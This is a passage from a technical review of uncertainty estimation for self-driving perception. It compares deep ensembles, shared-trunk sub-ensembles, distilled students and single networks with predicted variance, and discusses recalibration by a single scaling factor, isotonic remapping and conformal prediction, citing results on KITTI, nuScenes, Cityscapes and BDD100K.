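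A cascade would save energy, but it runs the most members on the hardest frames, and the car has to meet its processing deadline on those frames too. The car might therefore still need a computer big enough for the whole ensemble.

### Members that take turns

The same object appears in many successive images, so a car can run a different ensemble member on each image. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, call this a *deep ensemble spread over time*. With five members, the first processes frame 1, the second frame 2, and so on, until the first runs again on frame 6. The system averages the predictions over the sequence. Each frame takes as much computation as a single network, but the car still has to store all five networks and may have to keep at least two in working memory at once.

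The method was tested on 30,000 sequences of traffic signs, each with 11 frames recorded at 15 frames per second. The last column gives results for 625 sequences of rarer signs.

| Method | Networks run per frame | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on rarer signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 1 | 94.85% | 0.21% | 87.42% |
| One network, all frames | 1 | 97.34% | 2.88% | 87.70% |
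| Five networks taking turns | 1 | 97.60% | 2.25% | 89.53% |
| Five networks on every frame | 5 | 97.64% | 2.25% | 89.41% |

Having the five members take turns across frames worked as well as running all five on every frame. But most of the gain in accuracy came from using more frames, which a single network can also do. The extra networks added about 0.3 percentage points overall and nearly 2 points on the rarer signs, where the results are noisier. Meding and colleagues also tested how well each method recognised signs that belonged to none of the trained classes. The single network was right 89.5% of the time and both ensembles 91.9%. After they rescaled each method's confidence with one constant fitted on held-out images, the single network reached 91.6% and the ensembles about 92%.

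Sudhakar and colleagues compare each new depth estimate with earlier estimates of the same region of space, and add the differences to the predicted variance. When they ran one of ten networks on each image in turn, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.96, compared with 1.33 for the full ensemble. A single network compared only with its own earlier estimates scored 1.11, using about 3% of the full ensemble's energy. Much of the benefit therefore came from the extra views. However, the method assumes that nothing in the scene moves, so it suits kerbs and parked cars better than moving vehicles.

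### Objects in view for only a few frames

Rotation runs only one member per frame, so members can't be compared on the same image. An object that has been visible for one frame has an estimate from only one member, which leaves no disagreement to measure. This happens when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van or a car cuts in from the next lane.

The earlier headway example shows the effect. Suppose the predicted variance is 1.5 m², the members' own errors have a variance of 4.4 m², and the system corrects perfectly for motion between frames:

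| Frames seen | Time since first frame, at 15 per second | Expected disagreement (m²) | Half-width of 90% interval from the expected variance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.07 s | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.13 s | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.27 s | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The interval is narrowest in the first frame, when the estimate is least reliable because there is nothing to average. A simple remedy is to assume a large disagreement for every new object until several members have processed it. The car could also run all the members on the small part of the image that contains the object.

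Motion causes a second problem. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, it shrinks by 0.67 m between frames. Five perfect networks taking turns would then give estimates with a variance of 0.9 m², all of it from real movement. The system has to subtract this movement before it can treat the remaining variance as disagreement.

The controller needs the closing speed, and running the ensemble's members in rotation makes that speed harder to measure. With a single network, a constant error cancels out when the controller subtracts one distance from the next. With rotation, if one member's estimates are 1 m longer than the next member's, subtracting them over a fifteenth of a second adds a false 15 m/s to the closing speed. Comparing each member's estimate only with its own previous one, a third of a second earlier, would avoid this. Classifying traffic signs doesn't raise the issue, since a sign's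 class stays the same as the car approaches.

### Sharing the early layers

The members of a *sub-ensemble* share most of one network and have separate final layers. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) proposes training a complete network first, then fixing its early layers (the trunk) and training several new sets of final layers (the heads) from different random starts. For each image, the trunk runs once and every head uses its output.

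The amount of computation saved depends on where the network splits into separate heads. If the shared trunk accounts for 80% of one network's computation, a model with five heads requires 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as much computation as one network, compared with five times as much for a full ensemble of five. Valdenegro-Toro measured speedups of 1.5 to 2.5 times on CIFAR-10, with an error about 2% higher than a full ensemble's.

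The heads can disagree only in how they process the trunk's output. If the trunk discards the faint edge between a white trailer and a bright sky, no head can recover it. Sharing a trunk therefore gives the members more errors in common. In a test with networks trained on house numbers, Valdenegro-Toro measured how often an unfamiliar photograph received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Five full networks scored 98.6%, five heads 95.7%, and 15 heads 97.3%.

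### Several groups of queries in one detector

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) shares even more of the network. It applies to detection transformers, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder searches those features for objects using a set of learned vectors called *object queries*. Each query can return a class, a confidence and a box.

An existing training method trains such a detector with five separate groups of queries, but normally discards four of them after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and prevents them from exchanging information, so a single pass produces a separate, full set of boxes from each group. It then clusters overlapping boxes of the same class and uses the spread within each cluster as the uncertainty in position. If only two of the five groups detect an object, its confidence falls to two fifths of the highest score.

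The groups share all encoder and decoder weights and differ only in their queries. Yang and colleagues compared them with five separately trained decoders on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and on a version with simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 m. Calibration error here is the gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. Detection quality combines accuracy with the quality of the predicted uncertainty, and higher scores are better.

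| Method | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | Detection quality, clear | Detection quality, fog | Decoder time (ms) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 11.8 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 43.2 |
| MC dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 43.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 89.3 |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 43.5 |
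| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.4 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 43.5 |

In clear weather, GroupEnsemble achieved 70% of the deep ensemble's reduction in calibration error in about a third of the decoder time. In fog it achieved only 54%. We would expect this if shared weights lead to shared errors on unfamiliar images, although two datasets are not much evidence. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the calibration errors were 11.1 for the single model, 9.2 for the deep ensemble and 10.3 for GroupEnsemble.

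The deep ensemble in this comparison was a sub-ensemble, because its five decoders shared one frozen encoder. Five complete detectors would have about 216 million weights and might have done better in fog. They would also have been slower than the reported times, which leave out the encoder. The decoders ran one after another to save memory, which accounts for much of the difference in speed.

The single model's low detection quality is weak evidence against the sceptics' view, because that model gave no uncertainty for its boxes. A single detector with a variance output would have been a fairer comparison. Even if a detector's confidence that an object is a car is calibrated, its interval for the car's distance may not have the right coverage.

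### One network trained to copy ten

*Distillation* trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the output of an ensemble, the teacher. *Efficient Multi-task Uncertainties for Joint Semantic Segmentation and Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) tested this method on Cityscapes with networks that label every pixel and estimate its depth. The student learned depth from the true values and depth variance partly from the total variance of a ten-member teacher.

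In the table, a depth is accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and a pixel is certain if its uncertainty is below the average for its image.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Certain pixels that were accurate | Inaccurate pixels that were uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 7.54 | 74.5% | 47.2% | 22 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, ten heads | 7.44 | 75.1% | 46.3% | 212 ms |
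| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 7.16 | 76.3% | 49.3% | 743 ms |
| Distilled student | 6.98 | 77.2% | 49.1% | 22 ms |

These results support the sceptics more strongly than the classification results do, because they concern distances in street scenes. Ten networks took 34 times as long as one and improved both uncertainty scores by only about two percentage points. The student did about as well as its teacher and ran as fast as a single network. Part of its advantage may come from extra training, since it started from a finished network's weights and trained for another 100 passes through the data.

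These scores measure ranking within an image, so they cannot show whether a single network's intervals are the right size. The student also outputs only one variance, so a driving system that treats noise and disagreement differently cannot use it. Because the student learned the teacher's variance on training scenes, with some changes of colour, its variance may not rise on a fire truck as the teacher's might.

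A plain network with a variance output also did well in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapted Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained depth model. On Cityscapes, the smallest version marked 70.6% of inaccurate pixels as uncertain, compared with 65.4% for a sub-ensemble of ten heads that took nearly three times as long. The heads had no variance outputs, so this compares predicted variance alone with disagreement alone. On aerial photographs, though, the single network marked only 23.7% of inaccurate pixels, compared with 46.7% for the sub-ensemble. According to the paper, the large distances in those photographs inflated the negative log-likelihood and made the variance harder to learn.

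## The view that interval widths must be set on held-out data

A network that fits its training images closely can learn variances that are too small for new images. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) also describes this problem. An ensemble can have the same problem because each member learns its variance in the same way.

The fourth group of researchers therefore does not trust a variance, whether from one network or many, until someone has compared it with real errors on *held-out* images, which were not used in training. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, made this comparison for deep ensembles on eight small datasets, with targets such as wine quality. They squared the gap between stated and actual frequency at each of several confidence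 levels and added up the results. The totals ranged from 0.027 to 0.242. With ten levels, that would mean a typical gap of 5 to 16 percentage points.

An approximate Bayesian network beat the ensemble on only two of the eight datasets before recalibration, and on all eight afterwards. This suggests that recalibration mattered more than the choice of method, but it doesn't prove that either method is better, because Kuleshov and colleagues didn't recalibrate the ensembles.

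Errors of scale are also common in driving data. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, compared depth errors on KITTI with the uncertainty that various networks predicted. The scale was wrong for every estimate they evaluated, with actual errors between 0.6 and 6 times as large as predicted.

### One factor for every standard deviation

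The simplest correction, which Levi and colleagues propose, multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. They choose the factor that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images. For Gaussian predictions, this takes only three steps:

1. Divide each held-out error by its stated standard deviation.
2. Square these ratios and average them.
3. Take the square root of the average.

If the average is 1.96, the factor is 1.4. In the five-member example, the standard deviation then rises from 2.24 to 3.13 m, and the 90% interval widens from 20 ± 3.7 m to 20 ± 5.1 m.

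Levi and colleagues tested this on an object detector trained on everyday photographs. They fitted a factor for each of a box's four coordinates on about 6,000 KITTI images and checked the result on 1,500 others. They grouped the boxes by predicted standard deviation and measured the relative gap between predicted and actual error in each group. With factors of only 1.1 to 1.2, the average gap fell from 13–25% to 5–8%.

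Fitting a single factor takes little data and leaves the estimates, their ranking and the Gaussian form unchanged, so a controller can use the corrected variance as before. But squaring makes the factor sensitive to rare large errors. Among 199 held-out cases, a single error of ten standard deviations adds 0.5 to the average squared ratio, enough to move the factor from 1.2 to 1.4.

### Remapping the confidence levels

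If the errors aren't Gaussian, no single factor will be right at every confidence level. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues corrects each level separately. Suppose a network states a distance that the true headway should stay below 95% of the time, but only 80 of 100 held-out headways do so. The method relabels that point as the 80% point. In full:

1. For each held-out image, find the probability that the network gave to headways up to the true one.
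2. For every level, count the share of images for which this probability is no higher than the level.
3. Fit a curve from stated levels to actual shares that never slopes downwards. This is called *isotonic regression*.
4. For a new image, look up the stated levels whose actual shares are 5% and 95%. The distances at those levels are the ends of the 90% interval.

In the five-member example, suppose 5% of held-out headways fall below the predicted 1.8th percentile and 5% fall above the predicted 98.2nd percentile. These percentiles are 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, so the 90% interval becomes 20 ± 4.7 m.

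Remapping can also handle lopsided errors, such as those of a network that mostly overestimates. However, the corrected distribution is no longer Gaussian, so it is awkward to use in trackers and controllers that take a mean and a variance as input.

Levi and colleagues object that this kind of calibration can be meaningless. They gave 50,000 artificial cases random standard deviations between 1 and 10, unrelated to the real noise. After remapping with 6,000 held-out cases, the stated and actual frequencies matched almost perfectly, even though the error bars contained no information. The objection applies more to coverage as a test than to remapping itself. By their own score on KITTI, remapping did better than the single factor for the position of a box and worse for its width and height.

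### Ranking the held-out errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the interval's width from a ranking of held-out errors. Each error needs a score, and a natural one for a deep ensemble is the size of the error divided by the total standard deviation. With 199 held-out images and a 90% target, the steps are:

1. Calculate |error| ÷ standard deviation for each image.
2. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest.
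3. Take the score in position (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180.
4. For each new image, multiply the standard deviation by that score to get the half-width of the interval.

If the 180th score is 2.1, the five-member interval becomes 20 ± 4.7 m instead of 20 ± 3.7 m.

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) gives the cutoff's position among the held-out scores, ranked from lowest to highest, as (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out cases and α is the allowed miss rate. The extra 1 counts the new image. With 199 held-out cases and a 10% miss rate, the position is 180. Before the new image's true distance is known, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 180 is 180/200, or 90%.

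This argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. It doesn't require Gaussian errors or even a good variance. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), which measures depth with projected stripes of light, applies the method to an ensemble's standard deviation and treats it as a heuristic signal whose absolute size is meaningless until calibrated. With a bad variance, the intervals keep their coverage but become wider, because they have to be wide everywhere to make up for the cases where the variance is wrong.

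If a new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its interval is guaranteed to contain the truth with a probability of at least 90%. That probability is an average over all possible held-out sets and new cases, but an engineer has only one held-out set. Coverage on new images varies from one held-out set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around 90% for sets of 199 cases and about 0.7 points for sets of 1,999.

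The coverage guarantee also does not hold separately for near cars, far cars and fire trucks. *CLEAR* cites proofs that a method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee the stated coverage for every possible input only if its intervals are infinitely wide.

Very high confidence requires a lot of held-out data. With 199 cases, setting the interval width by the largest score guarantees only 199/200, or 99.5%, coverage. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a million with a finite interval requires at least 999,999 cases.

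To compare the methods on one set of errors, suppose 90% of the held-out errors are within 2.1 stated standard deviations, 99% are within 4.5, and the single factor is 1.4. Large errors are then more common than under a Gaussian.

| Method | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 ± 3.7 m | 20 ± 5.8 m |
| One factor | 20 ± 5.1 m | 20 ± 8.1 m |
| Remapping or conformal prediction | 20 ± 4.7 m | 20 ± 10.1 m |

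The single factor makes the 90% interval slightly too wide and the 99% interval too narrow. The narrow 99% interval is the more serious problem for a controller that relies on it to avoid a collision. But with only 199 cases, the 99% width depends on the two or three largest errors, so another held-out set could easily give a very different width.

### Frames, cities and weather

Driving data can violate exchangeability because consecutive frames are often similar. At ten frames per second, 199 consecutive frames might cover about 20 seconds behind one vehicle. Their scores might all be close to 0.5, while those from the next drive might all be close to 3. A new frame from the next drive would then rank above all 199.

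Calibrating on one random frame from each of 199 drives would restore the guarantee for a random frame from a 200th drive, provided the drives are exchangeable. But this requires 199 drives instead of 20 seconds of video, and the misses could still be concentrated in a few drives. A new city or a first snowfall breaks exchangeability, and recalibrated intervals can then miss more often than stated.

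*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that the standard method needs adapting for time series. The simplest adaptation is to divide the allowed miss rate among the time steps. For a three-step plan with an overall miss rate of 10%, each step gets 3.3%, so with 199 held-out drives the method would use the 194th score instead of the 180th. This handles dependence between the steps of one plan, but the drives still have to be exchangeable.

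*Adaptive* versions change the width as the car drives. For a 90% target, a miss widens the next interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles only where one interval in ten misses. Coverage is therefore roughly right over a long period, even if the weather changes. It isn't guaranteed for the next frame, though, and many of the misses may come just as snow begins. The car also has to learn the true distance soon after each estimate, which a test vehicle with a laser scanner could do but a car with only cameras couldn't.

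*Grouped* versions calibrate each kind of case separately, for example near and far cars or dry and wet roads. The guarantee then holds within each group, so good coverage of near cars can't hide poor coverage of far ones. Each group needs its own held-out cases, so ten groups of 199 take 1,990, and a snow group requires held-out images taken in snow. The system must also be able to assign each image to a group while driving, which rules out grouping by true distance.

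### One factor for two kinds of variance

Using a single factor also assumes that predicted variance and disagreement are wrong by the same proportion. We can't test this on a held-out set from familiar roads, because the members hardly disagree there. Almost all the variance is predicted variance, so the factor mainly corrects predicted variance.

If the factor of 1.4 came from such a set, it indicates that predicted variance should be about twice as large, which would raise the 1.5 m² in the five-member example to 2.9 m². It doesn't show whether the disagreement of 3.5 m² is the right size. If it is, the total should be 6.4 m² and the 90% interval 20 ± 4.2 m. If the disagreement should be four times as large, the total is 16.9 m² and the interval is 20 ± 6.8 m. Multiplying the original width by 1.4 gives 20 ± 5.1 m in both cases. How disagreement is scaled matters most for images like the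 fire truck, where it makes up most of the variance.

*CLEAR* uses two factors, one for each part:

estimate ± (γ₁ × aleatoric half-width + γ₂ × epistemic half-width).

For each of more than 4,000 ratios of γ₂ to γ₁, the method finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the target coverage on held-out data. It then picks the ratio with the best combined score for coverage and width. In one test on 17 datasets, deep ensembles supplied the epistemic part and a separate method supplied the aleatoric part. With all three adjusted to the same coverage, the combination's 95% intervals were on average 28.6% narrower than those from the ensemble's disagreement alone and 13.4% narrower than those from the aleatoric part alone.

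These comparisons are with each part alone, so they don't show how much two factors improve on one factor for the total. None of the 17 datasets contains road images. According to the paper, two factors could overfit with fewer than about 150 held-out cases, and a fixed ratio could do marginally better where someone knows in advance what kind of uncertainty to expect.

Its study of house prices shows how much the best ratio can vary. With only two facts about each house, the ratio was 0.64. With all 80 facts but only a fifth of the training data, it was 100, the highest value the search allowed. A ratio fitted on one set of roads may therefore be wrong for another. On a set where the ensemble members almost never disagreed, nearly every ratio would give the same intervals, so the data couldn't be used to find the best one.

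Engineers could get around this by keeping some kinds of scene out of training, such as every scene with a fire truck, and using them for calibration. The networks then could not learn from those images, and coverage would depend on how common the unfamiliar scenes were in the held-out set.

### Calibrate the average, not the members

Engineers could calibrate each member before averaging, or calibrate the average. The research on this choice is about classifiers, which are usually calibrated by *temperature scaling*. This method divides a network's raw class scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, much as variance scaling multiplies every standard deviation by one constant.

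*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* compared both orders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Average, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4 |

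Calibrating the members first gave the worst ensemble. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove a result that explains this. A calibrated classifier is right as often as its average confidence implies. Averaging classifiers' predictions can't raise average confidence, but it usually raises accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 7.6 points with no matching rise in confidence, so the ensemble was underconfident.

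Engineers evidently need to fit the correction to the ensemble's final output, whether they apply it before or after averaging. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference between applying the temperature before and after averaging, but it chose the temperature that gave the ensemble the best score, even when it applied that temperature to the members. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also applies one shared temperature to all the members before averaging.

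The same reasoning applies to distances. In the earlier example of calibrated members, the ensemble's total variance was 5 m², but its expected squared error was only 3 m². A factor fitted to the total would be √(3/5), or about 0.77, which would narrow the intervals. Recalibration can therefore correct an ensemble that is too cautious as well as one that is overconfident.

### Corrections tested on road data

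The clearest test of simple corrections for driving is in *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019). It studied a single network that detects cars in LiDAR scans, which measure distance with laser pulses, and predicts a variance for each car's position and size. The network was overconfident at high confidence levels. During training, its calibration got worse even as its position errors kept falling, so improving a detector's accuracy doesn't necessarily improve its calibration.

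They fitted each correction on half of the KITTI validation set, then measured calibration error on the other half and on nuScenes, which has different cities, weather and sensors.

| Correction | KITTI, position along the road | KITTI, all outputs | nuScenes, fitted on KITTI | nuScenes, fitted on 1% of nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| One factor per output | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.078 |
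| Remapping | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.120 | 0.030 |

Remapping worked best when there was enough data. With only 0.4% of the KITTI calibration data, it did much worse, while the single factors still worked well. Corrections from KITTI removed a little over 40% of the error on nuScenes, and using a small amount of local data removed much more. A company that moves its cars to a new city may therefore need only a modest number of labelled scans to recalibrate them.

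Feng and colleagues corrected each output separately, which can make the interval for headway too wide. For vehicles straight ahead, errors in the position of a car's centre and in its length had a correlation of 0.62, because the detector located the near end well and the far end badly. These errors partly cancel in the rear bumper's position, which is the centre minus half the length, but adding the two calibrated variances would treat them as independent. It would be better to calibrate the headway itself.

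In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2022) argue that calibration doesn't need held-out data. During training, their method divides each error in a batch by its predicted standard deviation. If the network is calibrated, these ratios follow a standard Gaussian, and sums of their squares follow a chi-squared distribution. The loss includes a penalty for departures from that distribution.

For depth on KITTI, this reduced the calibration error from 2.39 to 0.074 (in hundredths), while a single factor fitted on held-out data lowered it only to 2.36. The root mean squared error rose slightly, from 2.85 to 2.91. For object detection, the calibration error fell from 0.304 to 0.162 on KITTI and from 0.224 to 0.126 on Cityscapes, while a single factor didn't help on either dataset. Average precision, a measure of how well the detector finds objects, fell from 54.5 to 51.9 on KITTI and hardly changed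 on Cityscapes.

These are strong results against relying on one factor. However, Bhatt and colleagues assume that epistemic uncertainty is low and that the data are independent draws from one source. A network that has nearly memorised its training images could satisfy the penalty with variances that match its tiny training errors. Checking the intervals on images the network hasn't seen is still the only way to detect this.

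Kim and Huang use held-out images without labels. They studied networks that learn depth by reconstructing one camera view from another, without measured distances. For one network, MonoProb, the typical error was 1.94 times as large as its predicted uncertainty implied. They calculated depth from pairs of images from side-by-side cameras and treated the difference from the network's depth as the error. They then derived a single scaling factor for the uncertainty from the median ratio of error to predicted uncertainty. The factor was 2.26, compared with 2.15 from LiDAR measurements, and it brought the ratio on test images down to 0.96. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, the factors with and without labels agreed to within 8%.

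The KITTI factor worked less well on nuScenes, which has no such image pairs. MonoProb's errors there were still 1.4 times as large as stated. Even on KITTI, a single factor left the uncertainty too small for the nearest objects, which matter most for braking. Using a separate factor for each combination of stated uncertainty and depth roughly halved the remaining error across distances.

They got their best results by retraining the uncertainty output to predict where the network's depth differed from that of a second network with another design, then applying the single factor. In the nearest range, the ratio of error to stated uncertainty fell from about 3 to 0.96. The factor was essential because the two networks' depth estimates were closer to each other than either was to LiDAR, so their raw disagreement was too small. This is good evidence for using disagreement to decide where intervals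 should be wide and held-out data to decide how wide, though the method can't help where both networks make the same mistake.

Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to driving tasks. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a score on 13 features of each detected box, such as its size and its distance from the image edge. Compared with standard conformal prediction, this cut the interval width from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% coverage and added about 3.5 ms per frame on a small computer. A better uncertainty signal is therefore still worth having after recalibration, though measuring coverage alone would not show the benefit.

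*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) is the only one of these driving studies that recalibrates a deep ensemble's total variance. It predicts the positions of highway vehicles up to five seconds ahead and applies a conformal correction to the combined uncertainty in their two position coordinates. After the correction, coverage on test data was close to the 95% target. The same correction also worked for a version with MC dropout, so good coverage after recalibration is not evidence that the ensemble was the better choice.

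## Whether the intervals are calibrated in familiar driving scenes

The four views first disagree about how often the true value falls inside an ensemble's intervals, which can be measured directly. The easiest test uses scenes with the same kinds of roads, weather and cameras as the training data. If the intervals are poorly calibrated there, they are unlikely to be well calibrated in less familiar scenes.

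Very few papers report how often the true distance falls inside a deep ensemble's uncorrected intervals on KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo or Cityscapes, so most of the evidence is indirect. In their 2020 review, Feng and colleagues list the evaluation measures in 21 papers on object detectors that report uncertainty. Only two of the papers measured calibration. Most relied on average precision, which ignores the variance, so two detectors that draw identical boxes get the same score even if one states a variance a hundred times larger. Later work on depth mostly reports rankings or the NLL.

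### A variance for every pixel

The method for a single distance extends easily to a depth map. Each member outputs a depth and a variance at every pixel, on a grid shared by all members. In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2025) applied this method with ten members and computed the total variance at each pixel.

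A controller needs one headway from all the pixels on the lead car. Suppose the car covers 400 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 m. But if the network misjudges the size of the car, all 400 pixels are wrong in the same direction, and the average is still off by about 2 m. Reducing each member's pixels to one headway before comparing members gives the correct disagreement in headway. The predicted variances are harder to combine, because per-pixel variances contain no information about how the errors are correlated.

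Coverage, the share of pixels whose intervals contain the true value, also mostly describes nearby surfaces, because a car at 10 m covers 36 times as many pixels as the same car at 60 m.

### Matching boxes from different members

Object detectors are harder to handle because each member returns its own list of boxes. One member may detect eight cars and another nine, in a different order. The system must match the boxes that belong to the same car before it can compute a variance.

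Detectors usually measure the overlap of two boxes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A single detector proposes many boxes for each object, and a step called *non-maximum suppression* keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it. Feng and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, one that merged the members' boxes before suppression and one that merged them afterwards. In both, the merged box has the average position and a total variance for each coordinate.

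Running suppression on the members' pooled boxes keeps one member's box and discards the others, which loses the information about how much they disagree, although it would be simpler. Akola and Franchi (2023), in *How to effectively train an ensemble of Faster R-CNN object detectors*, compared suppression with two alternatives, using ensembles of three detectors. Soft suppression lowers the scores of overlapping boxes without deleting them. Weighted boxes fusion averages the matching boxes, weighted by confidence, and is the only one of the three methods that uses every member's position. The calibration error they report is for the class label, so it gives no information about the width of a box's interval.

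Akola and Franchi also tried a sub-ensemble in which one shared network proposes image regions and three heads refine them. Because the heads start from the same proposals, their boxes should be easier to match, but if the shared network proposes no region for a pedestrian, all three heads miss that pedestrian.

The matching rule can also limit how much disagreement is measured between ensemble members. Feng and colleagues matched boxes at an IoU of 0.9. For two identical boxes 50 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 2.6 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.9. Boxes that differ by more than that go into separate groups, so the members within each group appear to agree. A looser rule can put the boxes of two cars parked side by side into one group and produce a disagreement that isn't there.

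Ensemble members disagree most strongly over whether an object exists. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detection, groups its ensemble's boxes by class and position, then removes every group that contains only one box. A single box has no spread to measure, and many lone boxes are probably false alarms, but the rule can also remove real objects that are hard to see. If each of five members independently has a 20% chance of detecting a pedestrian, at least one detects the pedestrian 67% of the time, but at least two do so only 26% of the time. The rule would therefore discard the pedestrian in most of the cases where at least one member had detected it.

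Even if the ensemble keeps an object that only two of its five members detect, the measured disagreement is close to zero when those two agree on its position, although the other three detected nothing there. The position variance must therefore be reported with a separate confidence that the object exists. GroupEnsemble provides this by lowering an object's score when few groups detect it.

### Five detectors against one

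Feng and colleagues' comparison of ensembles with single detectors on road images is still the most careful. They trained every method on the same 70,000 images from BDD100K, a large and varied driving dataset, using the same detector design, and tested on BDD100K's validation images. The detectors covered seven kinds of road user, including cars, riders and pedestrians.

| Method | Average precision | Detection quality | NLL of boxes | Frames per second |
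|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with predicted variance | 28.5 | 33.3 | 15.27 | 15.0 |
| The same network, overlapping boxes fused | 28.7 | 36.6 | 13.06 | 9.8 |
| Five networks, merged before suppression | 29.2 | 33.2 | 15.24 | 6.1 |
| Five networks, merged after suppression | 29.2 | 32.5 | 15.23 | 3.4 |
| MC dropout without predicted variance | 28.1 | 18.2 | 2,806.52 | 2.5 |

An ensemble of five networks improved the NLL of the boxes by at most 0.04. Combining a single network's overlapping boxes with Bayesian inference, instead of deleting all but one, improved it by 2.21. The ensembles' calibration errors were also about the same as a single network's. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gain does not justify using several networks. They suggest that 70,000 training images leave little epistemic uncertainty for an ensemble to capture.

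In the last row, spread without a learned variance gives a very poor NLL on road images, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found on small datasets. Yet its calibration error on these familiar images was about 0.04, similar to that of the best method in the study. The two scores differ because a box with a variance near zero can add thousands to the NLL but counts as only one miss when we measure coverage. A low calibration error therefore doesn't rule out a few extremely overconfident boxes.

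Two choices in the study also made it hard for an ensemble to do well. The matching rule capped the disagreement, and the NLL included only boxes with an IoU above 0.7. For a box 50 pixels wide, that cutoff excludes any sideways error of more than 8.8 pixels, so the score left out the large errors that disagreement is supposed to help detect. The comparison is good evidence that five networks add almost nothing for objects that one network already places well, but much weaker evidence about objects that a network places badly.

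### Depth studies measure ranking

The depth studies favour ensembles slightly more, though they don't measure coverage either. Landgraf and colleagues found that using ten members in a depth-only network on Cityscapes lowered the root mean squared error from 7.45 to 7.22. The share of inaccurate pixels with high uncertainty rose from 47.6% to 48.6%, and the time per image from 18 to 627 milliseconds. Adding members improved the depth estimates more than the uncertainty estimates. In a network that also labels each pixel, increasing the ensemble from two members to twenty cut the error from 7.46 to just under 7.15, but the uncertainty scores stopped improving noticeably after 12.

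As in the distillation study described earlier, a pixel counts as uncertain if its variance is above its image's average, so these scores measure only how well the variances rank pixels. The accuracy test is also loose, because an estimate of 20 m counts as accurate whenever the true distance is between 16 and 25 m. In an interval test on Cityscapes, some apparent misses would be errors in the reference depths, because those come from a pair of cameras.

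*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* uses the median instead of the average as its threshold, so half the pixels in every image count as uncertain. Picking pixels at random would therefore catch about half of the inaccurate ones. On Cityscapes, the smallest model with a predicted variance caught 70.6% of them, the middle one 63.5% and the largest 62.0%. Root mean squared error fell from 7.74 for the smallest model to 6.56 for the largest. Because the larger models estimated distance better but were worse at flagging inaccurate pixels, a team that picks a model by its accuracy could get less useful error bars.

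### Direct counts of coverage

In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) tested an ensemble of five detectors on COCO's everyday photographs. The intervals were meant to contain all four sides of an object's true box 90% of the time, but the ensemble's did so for 21% of objects. A single detector that predicts its own variance did worse, at 8%.

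Covering all four sides of a box is harder than covering a single headway. If each side had 90% coverage and the errors were independent, all four intervals would be right for 66% of the boxes. By the same reasoning, 21% for the box corresponds to about 68% for each side, which is still far too low. The ensemble's intervals averaged 12 pixels wide. Fixed-width intervals set on held-out images, with one detector of the same design, had to average 55 pixels to reach 88% coverage.

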